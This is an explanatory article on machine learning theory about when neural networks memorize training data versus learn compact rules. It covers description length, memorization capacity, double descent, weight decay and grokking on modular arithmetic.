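# How compute and data budgets determine whether neural networks learn compact abstractions or memorize

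## Memorizing, abstracting and the budgets that affect them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the colours of a photograph's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label. The training loss measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples, usually as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The test loss is the same quantity on examples kept out of training. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the training loss. At each step, a computer works out whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, then changes all the parameters slightly in those directions.

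This procedure does not use the test loss, and a network can reach a low training loss in very different ways. Memorization means storing information about particular training examples that does not help predict new ones. Generalization means predicting correctly on examples outside the training data. It often depends on a compact abstraction, a representation or rule that takes far fewer bits to describe than the examples it accounts for.

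A language model that gives the right digits for 2 to the power of 100 may have memorized them or calculated them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that reproducing a training example does not prove memorization. The paper measures memorization as the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the description of an example, beyond the saving already possible with a reference model of the general process. A reference model that can do arithmetic can already produce the digits of 2 to the power of 100, so they count as generalization, while a stranger's telephone number would count as memorization because the reference model could not predict it.

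### Networks that fit random labels

Classical learning theory ties generalization to the flexibility of the whole family of functions that training can choose from. If the family is small enough, low error on the training data guarantees, with high probability, low error on new data from the same source. The theory gives no such guarantee for a family that can fit any set of labels.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks can memorize their training data. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of images with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A small version of Inception, an image network, with about 1.65 million parameters, learned to match 100% of the random labels. On test photographs it scored 9.78%, no better than chance. When the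 same network was trained with the same optimizer on the same photographs with their true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, with over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

The network was able to memorize its entire training set in both runs, yet it generalized in one of them, so that ability cannot by itself explain the outcome.

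*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that no new theory is needed to explain how a model can both fit noise and generalize. Wilson fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial fits pure noise, but it comes out nearly straight when the data points lie on a line. It can represent an enormous family of functions, and the penalty gives the fitting procedure a soft preference for simple ones. Wilson also cites a theorem that bounds the error on new data by the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the function and shrinks with the number of examples.

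Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that explanations of this type are unsatisfactory. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a family of functions, while the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of a single function and, they argue, use the word "simplicity" where a proof is needed. Wilson's bound is a genuine theorem, but it depends on a measure of size chosen before seeing the data. It leaves open the partly empirical questions of why functions that are short by that measure should fit photographs of cats and lorries, and why gradient descent should find them.

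Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training photographs, but on unseen photographs they disagreed more and more as training went on, even as each grew more confident. Twenty networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both sets. When there is no rule to find, the starting weights determine how a network responds to inputs outside its training set.

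### A table and a rule, in bits

The idea of a "short" solution needs a unit. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, begins with strings of 10,000 bits. One string repeats 0001 for its whole length, and a one-line program prints it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. Any regularity in data permits a shorter description, and learning, on this view, consists in finding one. The two-part description length makes this exact. For data D and a hypothesis H it is

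L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. A hypothesis that predicts perfectly makes the second term zero. One that gives each answer some probability costs the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability per answer.

Researchers use division modulo 113 to study whether networks memorize or abstract. Numbers run from 0 to 112, and after 112 the count starts again at 0. The quotient a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For example, 1/2 is 57, since 2 × 57 = 114, which is 1 more than 113. There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 such problems. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, train small networks on half of them, 6,328 problems, and test on the rest. Each answer is one of 115 symbols (the 113 numbers and two signs), so storing an arbitrary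 answer takes log₂ 115, or about 6.85, bits. A table of all the training answers takes about 43,300 bits.

The rule can be written as a program that tries each number c from 0 to 112 and prints the one for which b × c leaves the remainder a when divided by 113. It takes about forty characters, or roughly 300 bits at eight bits a character. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but this matters little because the table is over a hundred times longer. The program also answers the 6,328 problems that the table leaves out.

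With only five examples the comparison reverses, since the table takes about 34 bits and the program still takes 300. The two are the same length at about 44 examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the general tradeoff as a fixed number of bits for the model plus a number of bits for the data that grows in proportion to the number of examples. A rule gives a shorter total description only when there are enough examples to make up for the bits needed to state it. Random labels have no rule to find, so the table remains the shortest description for any number of examples.

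Solutions can also mix a rule with memorization. If one in ten of the 6,328 answers is a misprint, the shortest description still includes the program for the rule, along with a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 13 bits for its position and 7 for its answer. The total is under 13,000 bits, most of which are for the memorized exceptions.

This accounting is hard to apply to a real network. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits, whereas the CIFAR-10 training labels take only 166,000. If every weight is counted at 32 bits, listing the labels always takes fewer bits than describing the network, even the one that generalizes. The weights therefore need a shorter code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that this means rounding the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision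 shifts the balance between the two parts. They instead use a method called prequential coding. They train the network on a first block of data, record how many bits it needs for the labels of the next block, add that block to the training set, and repeat. The total, minus the bits that the final network needs for the same labels, is their estimate of the model's length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this estimate tracked the gap between training and test performance with correlations of 0.9 or higher.

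Description length can measure what a network has learned, but gradient descent does not search for the shortest description, and no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a given network has learned a relatively short one.

### Five budgets

"More compute" can mean several things, and their effects differ. The table below lists five quantities that an experimenter can change and the direct effect of raising each.

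| Budget | Effect on a table of stored answers | Effect on a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | More room to hold it | More room, though a short rule needs little |
| Distinct data | Every new example makes it longer | Length stays the same |
| Training steps | More time to fit it | More time to find it |
| Regularization strength | Higher penalty if it needs large weights | Lower penalty if small weights suffice |
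| Compute per prediction | Little: a lookup takes one step | Makes rules with many steps usable |

Training compute, the figure that developers usually quote, grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples processed, including repeats, so it is not a sixth budget. For the same network, ten passes through 600 division problems take as much compute as one pass through 6,000. But memorizing the data in a table would take about 4,100 bits in the first case and 41,000 in the second.

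Adding parameters makes memorization possible and also speeds it up. Song and Ye found that larger networks fitted random answers in fewer passes through the data than smaller ones did. Attri and Guth found that networks also needed fewer passes to memorize a larger set of randomly labelled photographs. With the batch size held fixed, their fitted curve gives about 59 passes for 3,125 photographs and 36 for 50,000. They do not yet have an explanation for this. The larger set still took about ten times as many updates, because it had sixteen times as many photographs.

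Training steps are the budget with the least predictable effect, because longer training favors whichever solution the network learns later. In grokking, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect, so the network needs the extra steps to learn the rule. The image generators in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) learn the rule behind their training images first and begin to copy the images if training continues. Early stopping means ending training once the loss on held-out examples stops improving, even though the training loss could still fall. It would help those image generators but would stop a grokking network before it had learned anything general.

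Regularization is any device that steers training towards some solutions and away from others that fit equally well. The most common is weight decay. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, recommend, each step changes the weights θ according to

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) θₜ − α ∇fₜ(θₜ),

where ∇fₜ(θₜ) is the gradient of the loss on the current batch, α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and λ is the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.01, a weight that the gradient leaves alone loses 1% of its value per step and halves in 69 steps. Only weights that keep earning their size through a lower loss stay large. For plain gradient descent this amounts to adding a penalty of (λ/2α)‖θ‖², proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. For Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, the two procedures differ.

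*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a link between small weights and short rules for networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store each weight at a fixed precision. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute that function approaches K / log₂ K, in suitable units, as K grows. A function that can only be described by a long table therefore needs more weight than one that a short program can compute. The theorem concerns the best possible weights, which gradient descent may never reach, and experiments with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, have had mixed results. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, weight decay raised the test accuracy of the small Inception network only from 85.75% to 86.03%. It did not stop that network from fitting random labels,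 though it did stop Alexnet, an older design. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the gap between training and validation loss in language models shrinks steadily as decay gets stronger.

Compute per prediction is easy to overlook because in most networks it rises with the number of parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing networks that run through their layers once with networks that run through the same layers several times. On invented biographies, both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping added no room for facts. On nested arithmetic modulo 23, which the networks had to answer without writing down intermediate steps, a two-layer network scored 7.5% on the longest expressions without looping and 78% with six loops. A network with twelve separate layers, which used the same compute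 per prediction but had far more parameters, scored 34.8%. Compute per prediction matters for rules because applying a rule can take many steps. The division program may have to try 113 candidates, so a system with time for only one step could use only the table.

When experimenters fix total training compute instead of the number of parameters, loops use compute that could have gone into a larger network. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) found that, under this condition, networks without loops did best on stored knowledge at every level of compute, but the networks did not rank consistently on math word problems.

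### Compact and human-like

Two questions about these budgets are easy to confuse: when limits produce compact solutions, and whether compact solutions are human-like, in the sense that they sort the world roughly as people do.

A network can learn a compact abstraction that differs from the rule a person would use. Marty and colleagues discuss a classifier that has to tell water birds from land birds. In most training photographs the water birds have water behind them, so "look for water" is a short rule that is usually right. It is a compact abstraction by any count of bits, and it results from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions. A person would look at the bird instead, and would recognize a duck on a lawn as a water bird.

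People also remember many things that no short rule generates, such as names, birthdays and irregular verbs. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that some tasks require both generalization and memorization, so a learner that discarded every exception would fail at them. A network that kept only its rules might be more compact than a human mind but less like one. Testing this requires comparing the network with people's similarity judgements, reading times or brain recordings, because test loss and description length don't measure how closely it resembles a human mind.

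## How much a network can store, and why test error peaks near that limit

A network can memorize only as much information as its weights can store. To measure this limit, Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, which follow no rule, and counted the bits the models stored. A model's capacity is the largest number of bits it can store in this way.

Each string had 64 tokens, the units of text a language model processes, which are usually words or parts of words. The researchers drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down all the strings using the model's predictions. The saving, relative to 704 bits per string, ranges from zero for a model that has learned nothing and gives each token a probability of 1/2,048,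 to the full 704 for a model with perfect recall. Since no string helps to predict another, the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorized.

They kept the model and the length of training fixed, at a million steps of 2,048 strings each, and increased the number of distinct strings. The models memorized small collections completely, but for larger collections the total number of bits memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,650 strings. Given more strings than it can fully memorize, a model stores roughly the same total, with fewer bits for each string.

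Across models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew almost in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. These models used 16 bits of memory for each parameter. Doubling that to 32 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not increase capacity.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on what the networks could hold, because gradient descent may miss weights that would store more. The figure also depends on the design of the network and on what it has to store. Song and Ye applied the same method to two-layer networks that had to learn one random answer per problem, and got only 0.785 bits per parameter.

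### From random strings to text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens and with duplicates removed. The reference model, whose savings do not count as memorization, was a larger model trained on much more text. As the training set grew, memorization rose as the model filled up, then fell. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. For most models this happened at around 100,000 sequences.

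Models with very small training sets could always complete a training sequence when prompted with its first 32 tokens. With large training sets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for sequences the model had never seen. The memorization that remained was concentrated on unusual text. The researchers trained a model with 20 million parameters on 65,536 sequences of mostly English text, more than it could hold. Of the twenty sequences it memorized most, seventeen contained passages in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. Regularities learned from English do little to compress such passages, so they have to be stored one by one, like the misprints in the division table.

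Current language models are far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues compare a model of this size with its training set of 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 TB. That is less than four bits per token, closer to the size of compressed text than of raw text. Even so, the training set is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model 400 times larger than any in the random-string experiments, the model cannot have memorized more than about one part in 2,000 of its training data, though 3.6 GB is still enough for several thousand novels.

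Morris and colleagues suggest that test loss drops because a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads to generalization. To judge this explanation, it helps to know why test loss first rises.

### A peak that can be calculated

Statistics textbooks describe a U-shaped curve for test error as model size increases. Test error falls at first because a larger model can capture more of the real pattern, then rises because the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again.

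This happens even in linear regression, for which Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) derived an exact formula for the test error in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Suppose there are n training examples. Each consists of p numbers, called features, and an answer, which is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². The features are independent and normally distributed. The task is to estimate the p weights, so p is the size of the model.

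When a regression has far fewer coefficients (p) than training examples (n), it can't match every answer exactly, and the best fit averages out much of the noise. When p equals n, exactly one set of coefficients reproduces every training answer, including the noise, and some of these coefficients can be enormous. For example, if a line passes through two points 0.1 apart and noise has shifted one answer by 0.5, the slope is wrong by 5, and a prediction ten units away is wrong by about 50. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) explains the location of the peak with the smallest singular value of the training inputs, which measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least. The fit in effect divides the noise by this number, which tends to be closest to zero when p is near n.

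When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the result depends on which one the procedure picks. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent reaches this solution if it starts with all coefficients at zero. The paper also explains why extra features make that sum smaller. If one feature alone accounts for an error of 1, its coefficient is 1 and so is the square. Ten identical features can account for the same error with coefficients of 0.1 each, and their squares add up to 0.1. With many features, the model can therefore fit the noise through many small adjustments, which have little effect on new inputs.

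The average squared error that the noise causes on new inputs, called the variance, is

σ² p / (n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,

σ² n / (p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2,

and it is infinite in between. Above the threshold there is also an error called bias. The minimum-norm solution can only use directions that occur in the n training inputs, so on average it misses a share 1 − n/p of the true rule. This adds r²(1 − n/p), where r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. The table gives both for 100 examples. The last column adds them up for a rule whose signal is five times as strong as the noise.

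| Features | Variance, in units of σ² | Bias, in units of r² | Total in units of σ², if r² = 5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 4.6 |

Test error does fall a second time here, but the smallest model is still the best because the listed features in each row are assumed to contain the whole rule, so adding more can't help. Larger models can have lower error when small ones lack relevant information. Belkin, Hsu and Xu give an example with 40 examples and 100 variables that all matter, where the noise variance is 1/25 of the signal. Always predicting zero gives an expected squared error of 1.04. By their formula, a model with 30 randomly chosen variables has an error of 3.2, and one with all 100 has an error of 0.67, lower than any model below the threshold. If an analyst knew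 which variables were most useful and added those first, the best model would again be a small one.

Hastie and colleagues describe a case closer to learning an abstraction, in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities. Adding features then improves the estimate of those quantities, and the error can keep falling however large the model becomes.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) points out that the peak also appears when the model stays the same and the amount of data grows. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the variance from 1.02σ² to 10σ², and it takes about 200 examples to bring it back down to about where it started.

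### How the effect got its name

Wilson traces double descent to work by Opper and others in 1989. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the curve and made it widely known in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They fitted models with random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, then fell below the lowest error of any smaller model. For a two-layer neural network trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, which is the number of examples times the ten possible labels.

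In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and others extended this to modern deep networks. They found that test error can peak as model size, training time or the number of examples increases, according to *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020). In some experiments, they trained image networks for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. To unify the three kinds of peak, they defined a model's effective complexity as roughly the number of examples it can fit with a given training procedure. Test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so it can move the network past the peak, as adding parameters can. Mislabelled data made the peak much more pronounced, and early stopping made it smaller, according to *On The State of Data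 In Computer Vision* (2021).

### Removing the peak

The peak comes from fitting noise with huge coefficients, so a penalty on large coefficients should reduce it. Ridge regression does this by adding λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared training error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, calculated the effect separately for each direction in which the training inputs vary. In a direction with singular value γ, noise adds

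σ²γ² / (γ² + λ)²

to the test error. Without a penalty this is σ²/γ², which grows without limit as γ approaches zero. With a penalty it cannot exceed σ²/(4λ).

The penalty also shrinks the correct part of the fit, so λ should not be too large. For d features, the best value is dσ²/r². Noise and shrinkage together then add σ²/(γ² + λ) to the error in each direction, which is never more than the error from ignoring that direction. In one of their examples, with 500 features, σ² = 0.25 and r² = 1, the best λ is 125. In a direction where γ is 0.1, noise adds 25 to the error without the penalty, while noise and shrinkage together add 0.002 with it.

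Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for independent normal features and the best λ, more data never increases the expected test error, and they proved a similar result for model size. They also constructed an exception in which the features are not normally distributed and the amount of noise depends on the input. But in experiments with convolutional networks, a common design for images, a well-tuned penalty also removed the peak. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) suggest that regularization may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Developers usually regularize these models, for example with weight decay.

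Another remedy is to average many networks. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 photographs with completely random labels. The best prediction is then to give every class a probability of one in ten, which gives a test loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confidently wrong about new photographs. They also used a training method that adds noise to the weights and samples many plausible settings instead of settling on one. The average of these samples had a loss of 2.303, but the method also favours small weights, which may explain part of the improvement. Averages of up to 16 ordinary networks still got worse as their width approached the threshold.

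So a model can reach the limit of what it can fit without a jump in test error. The peak depends on both the model's capacity and which of the available solutions training finds.

### Does a lack of room force abstraction?

Limited capacity cannot produce abstraction on its own. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more random strings than the models could store, the models filled their capacity and learned nothing general, because random strings have no shared rule to learn. It is more plausible that, when the data do follow a rule, a network learns the rule because it has run out of room to store examples.

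Henighan, Carter and colleagues looked for this switch inside very small networks in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, or features, about ten of them nonzero. The network had to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Two numbers define a point on a plane, so the researchers could plot what the network had stored. They varied the number of training examples and kept the network and the number of training steps fixed.

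When trained on few examples, the network stored the examples themselves. It spaced them evenly around a circle, like the corners of a polygon, while its arrangement of the features looked disordered. With 5,000 examples or more, it stored features instead, arranging five of them as a pentagon and largely ignoring the other 9,995. This solution is compact but crude, because two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features accurately. Between these two extremes, the network followed neither pattern clearly, and test loss peaked. Outside researchers Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the main results, although Jermyn's network needed about 20,000 examples before it stored features.

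In both this experiment and the one on text, the researchers increased the amount of data. More examples take up more of the network's capacity, but they also show each regularity more often, which makes it easier to learn. The results seem to support the idea that a full network is forced to generalize, but the networks may have generalized because the regularities were easier to learn.

Jermyn tried to separate the two effects in a comment published with the paper. If a network switches to features because it has run out of room, then stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, should make it switch with fewer examples, but changing the weight decay made no difference. Instead, networks learned each feature once it had occurred about ten times in the training data, whether it was common or rare. This is evidence against the capacity explanation but does not refute it, because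 weight decay limits storage only indirectly and the pattern was less clear in networks that compressed the input into more than two numbers.

The second descent over model size is a bigger problem for the idea. The amount of data stays the same while the model grows, so the model has more room to memorize, yet past the threshold it generalizes better. In the regression example, the models with 110 and 1,000 features both reproduce all 100 training answers exactly, noise included, but the noise does 100 times less damage in the larger one. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes the same point in terms of information. As the model grows beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution stores a constant amount of information about its training data, and test error falls only because less of the stored noise affects predictions on new inputs.

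Larger models can do better because they can fit the data in more ways, including smoother ones. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves to ten data points using random features. The curves with 40 and 4,000 features both passed through all ten points, but the one with 4,000 was visibly smoother, and the scaled norm of its coefficients was about 159, compared with about 695 for the one with 40.

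There is some evidence that larger networks also learn solutions with shorter descriptions, which small coefficients alone don't guarantee. Wilson cites findings that larger networks can be easier to compress after training than smaller ones, and that larger language models have a stronger bias toward sequences with short descriptions. One possible reason is that flat solutions, in which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, take up a growing share of the possible weight settings as networks get larger. Such solutions need less precise weights, so they take fewer bits to write down. Wilson considers it an open question why larger models have this stronger simplicity bias.

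Networks can also generalize without coming close to their limit. Some of Song and Ye's small networks learned modular division without a separate memorization phase, even though they had the capacity to store every training answer.

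## Modular arithmetic: from a memorized table to a rule

Researchers have used modular arithmetic to study most closely how a network goes from memorizing answers to applying a rule. The task has a finite number of problems, so they can test a network on every problem left out of training. In some cases they have also worked out from the trained weights which rule the network uses.

Researchers first observed grokking, a late rise in test accuracy, in this kind of task. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in tables of operations on two symbols. One table was for division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network received no information about the numbers' size or order. It trained on half of the table.

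Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. The network and the data stayed the same, so the only budget that grew was training steps. This run used no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalization can begin.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues measured it for a table of 14,400 entries that gives the result of applying one reordering of five objects after another. When the training set covered 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed added 40 to 50% to the time needed to reach 99% test accuracy. At that rate, removing five points makes reaching that accuracy take five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With much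 larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together, so a long delay is typical only when the data are barely sufficient.

Networks can fail to learn a rule even when it is short. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized the training answers as if these were random and never generalized within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Addition on a circle

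In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon fitted the training sums, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) it could also solve the sums it hadn't been trained on.

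The network places each number on a circle. A number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. For k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 follow one another around the circle like the hours on a clock face. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn doesn't change the direction, just as adding 113 doesn't change a number modulo 113. For example, with k = 1, 50 sits at 159.3° and 80 at 254.9°. Their sum, 414.2°, is the same direction as 54.2°, the position of 17. This is correct because 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 more than 113.

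The network works with sines and cosines instead of angles. With w = 2πk/113, it proceeds as follows.

1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in its table of input symbols.
2. Its middle layers multiply these numbers and combine the products:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. Its output layer gives every candidate answer c the score
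   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. But with a single frequency, wrong answers can score almost as high. In the example, 18 scores 0.998 for k = 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer, 17, scores 5 and 18 scores about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, score 2.6.

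Nanda and colleagues tested this description by intervening in the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

They could also track the network gradually learning the rule during training. The five frequencies grew steadily, but test accuracy stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered on new problems. Test accuracy rose abruptly only near the end of the process, when weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

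Almost everyone would instead add 50 and 80, notice that 130 is more than 113, and subtract 113. The method the network learned and the human one are both compact abstractions that give the right answer to all 12,769 problems, so test accuracy does not distinguish them. The human method relies on the size of the numbers, which the network has no information about.

Networks do not all learn the same version of the rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that trained transformers use three to eight frequencies, and that networks learn different mechanisms under different training settings.

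*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a transformer turns modular multiplication into addition, although multiplication had seemed to need a more complicated method. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 6 is 3³, so 4 × 6 is 3⁷. Since 3⁶ is 1, this equals 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. The network can therefore place the exponents on a circle and add them. For division, it subtracts them. In ten networks trained on division, Song and Ye removed the four to nine strongest frequencies on this circle of exponents from the output layer, and median accuracy fell from 99.5% to 53.4%. Removing equally many randomly chosen frequencies lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

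### Which solution needs smaller weights

A network can still go on to learn the rule after it has fitted every training example. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as containing two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that contribute to the same outputs. One has memorized the training answers and the other applies the rule. The paper explains why the network learns the rule by comparing how large the weights must be for each circuit.

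The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training accuracy is perfect once the right answer has the highest logit on every example, but the loss can still fall. If there are two possible answers, a lead of 2 gives the right one a probability of 88%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the logits, which requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). When both circuits fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other can lower the total penalty.

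Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network has to store each new example and so needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits. The rule covers new examples without a larger norm. Memorization should therefore be more efficient up to a critical dataset size, and the rule more efficient beyond it.

This resembles the earlier comparison between a table and a program, with weight norm in place of bits. But a rule that takes one line of code can still need a large weight norm in a network. The table and the program were equally long in bits at about 44 examples, whereas Varma and colleagues estimated the critical size for addition modulo 113 at somewhat below 1,500.

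Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but generalization is delayed only if the network also learns the efficient circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating gradient descent on the strengths of two ready-made circuits. When both could grow equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss, without grokking. When the rule was less efficient than memorization, test loss never fell.

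They then tested the account's predictions on real networks. To measure the norm required for memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers. These networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when they had more examples to fit. Networks that had learned the rule needed about the same norm whatever the size of the training set, although the norm varied a lot between random starting weights.

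The account also predicted, more surprisingly, that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they generalized, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy dropped from near 100% to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted, because the strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient. The network saw no new or contradictory examples in this second phase, so having less data to fit was enough to make it replace the rule with memorized answers.

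Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six showed semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. In one, accuracy stopped at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that some of the six would also have improved with longer training. Semi-grokking is therefore weaker evidence than ungrokking, which showed a sharp threshold and also occurred on other tasks.

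Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account relies on weight decay, even though networks can grok without it, as in the million-step run on division. They suggest that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient circuits, but more slowly than weight decay does. They leave open why networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorize the table.

### Other explanations for the delay

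One answer is that learning the rule requires new features. A network can fit its training data by changing only how it combines the features its random starting weights produce. In some settings it does this first and learns better features later, and test accuracy rises only once it has them. For modular addition, the new features would be the numbers' positions on a circle. Song and Ye cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which a network that started with the numbers already arranged in a circle generalized immediately.

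However, late feature learning cannot be the only cause of late generalization. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) lists several models, including linear regression with weight decay, that generalize late even though their features never change.

*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay in generalization to the size of the weights. Networks with large weights can easily reach a low training loss, but test loss is low only when the weights are close to a particular smaller size. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits the training data quickly and generalizes only after its weights have slowly shrunk. By making the starting weights very large, *Omnigrok* also produced a milder form of grokking on digit images, film reviews and molecules.

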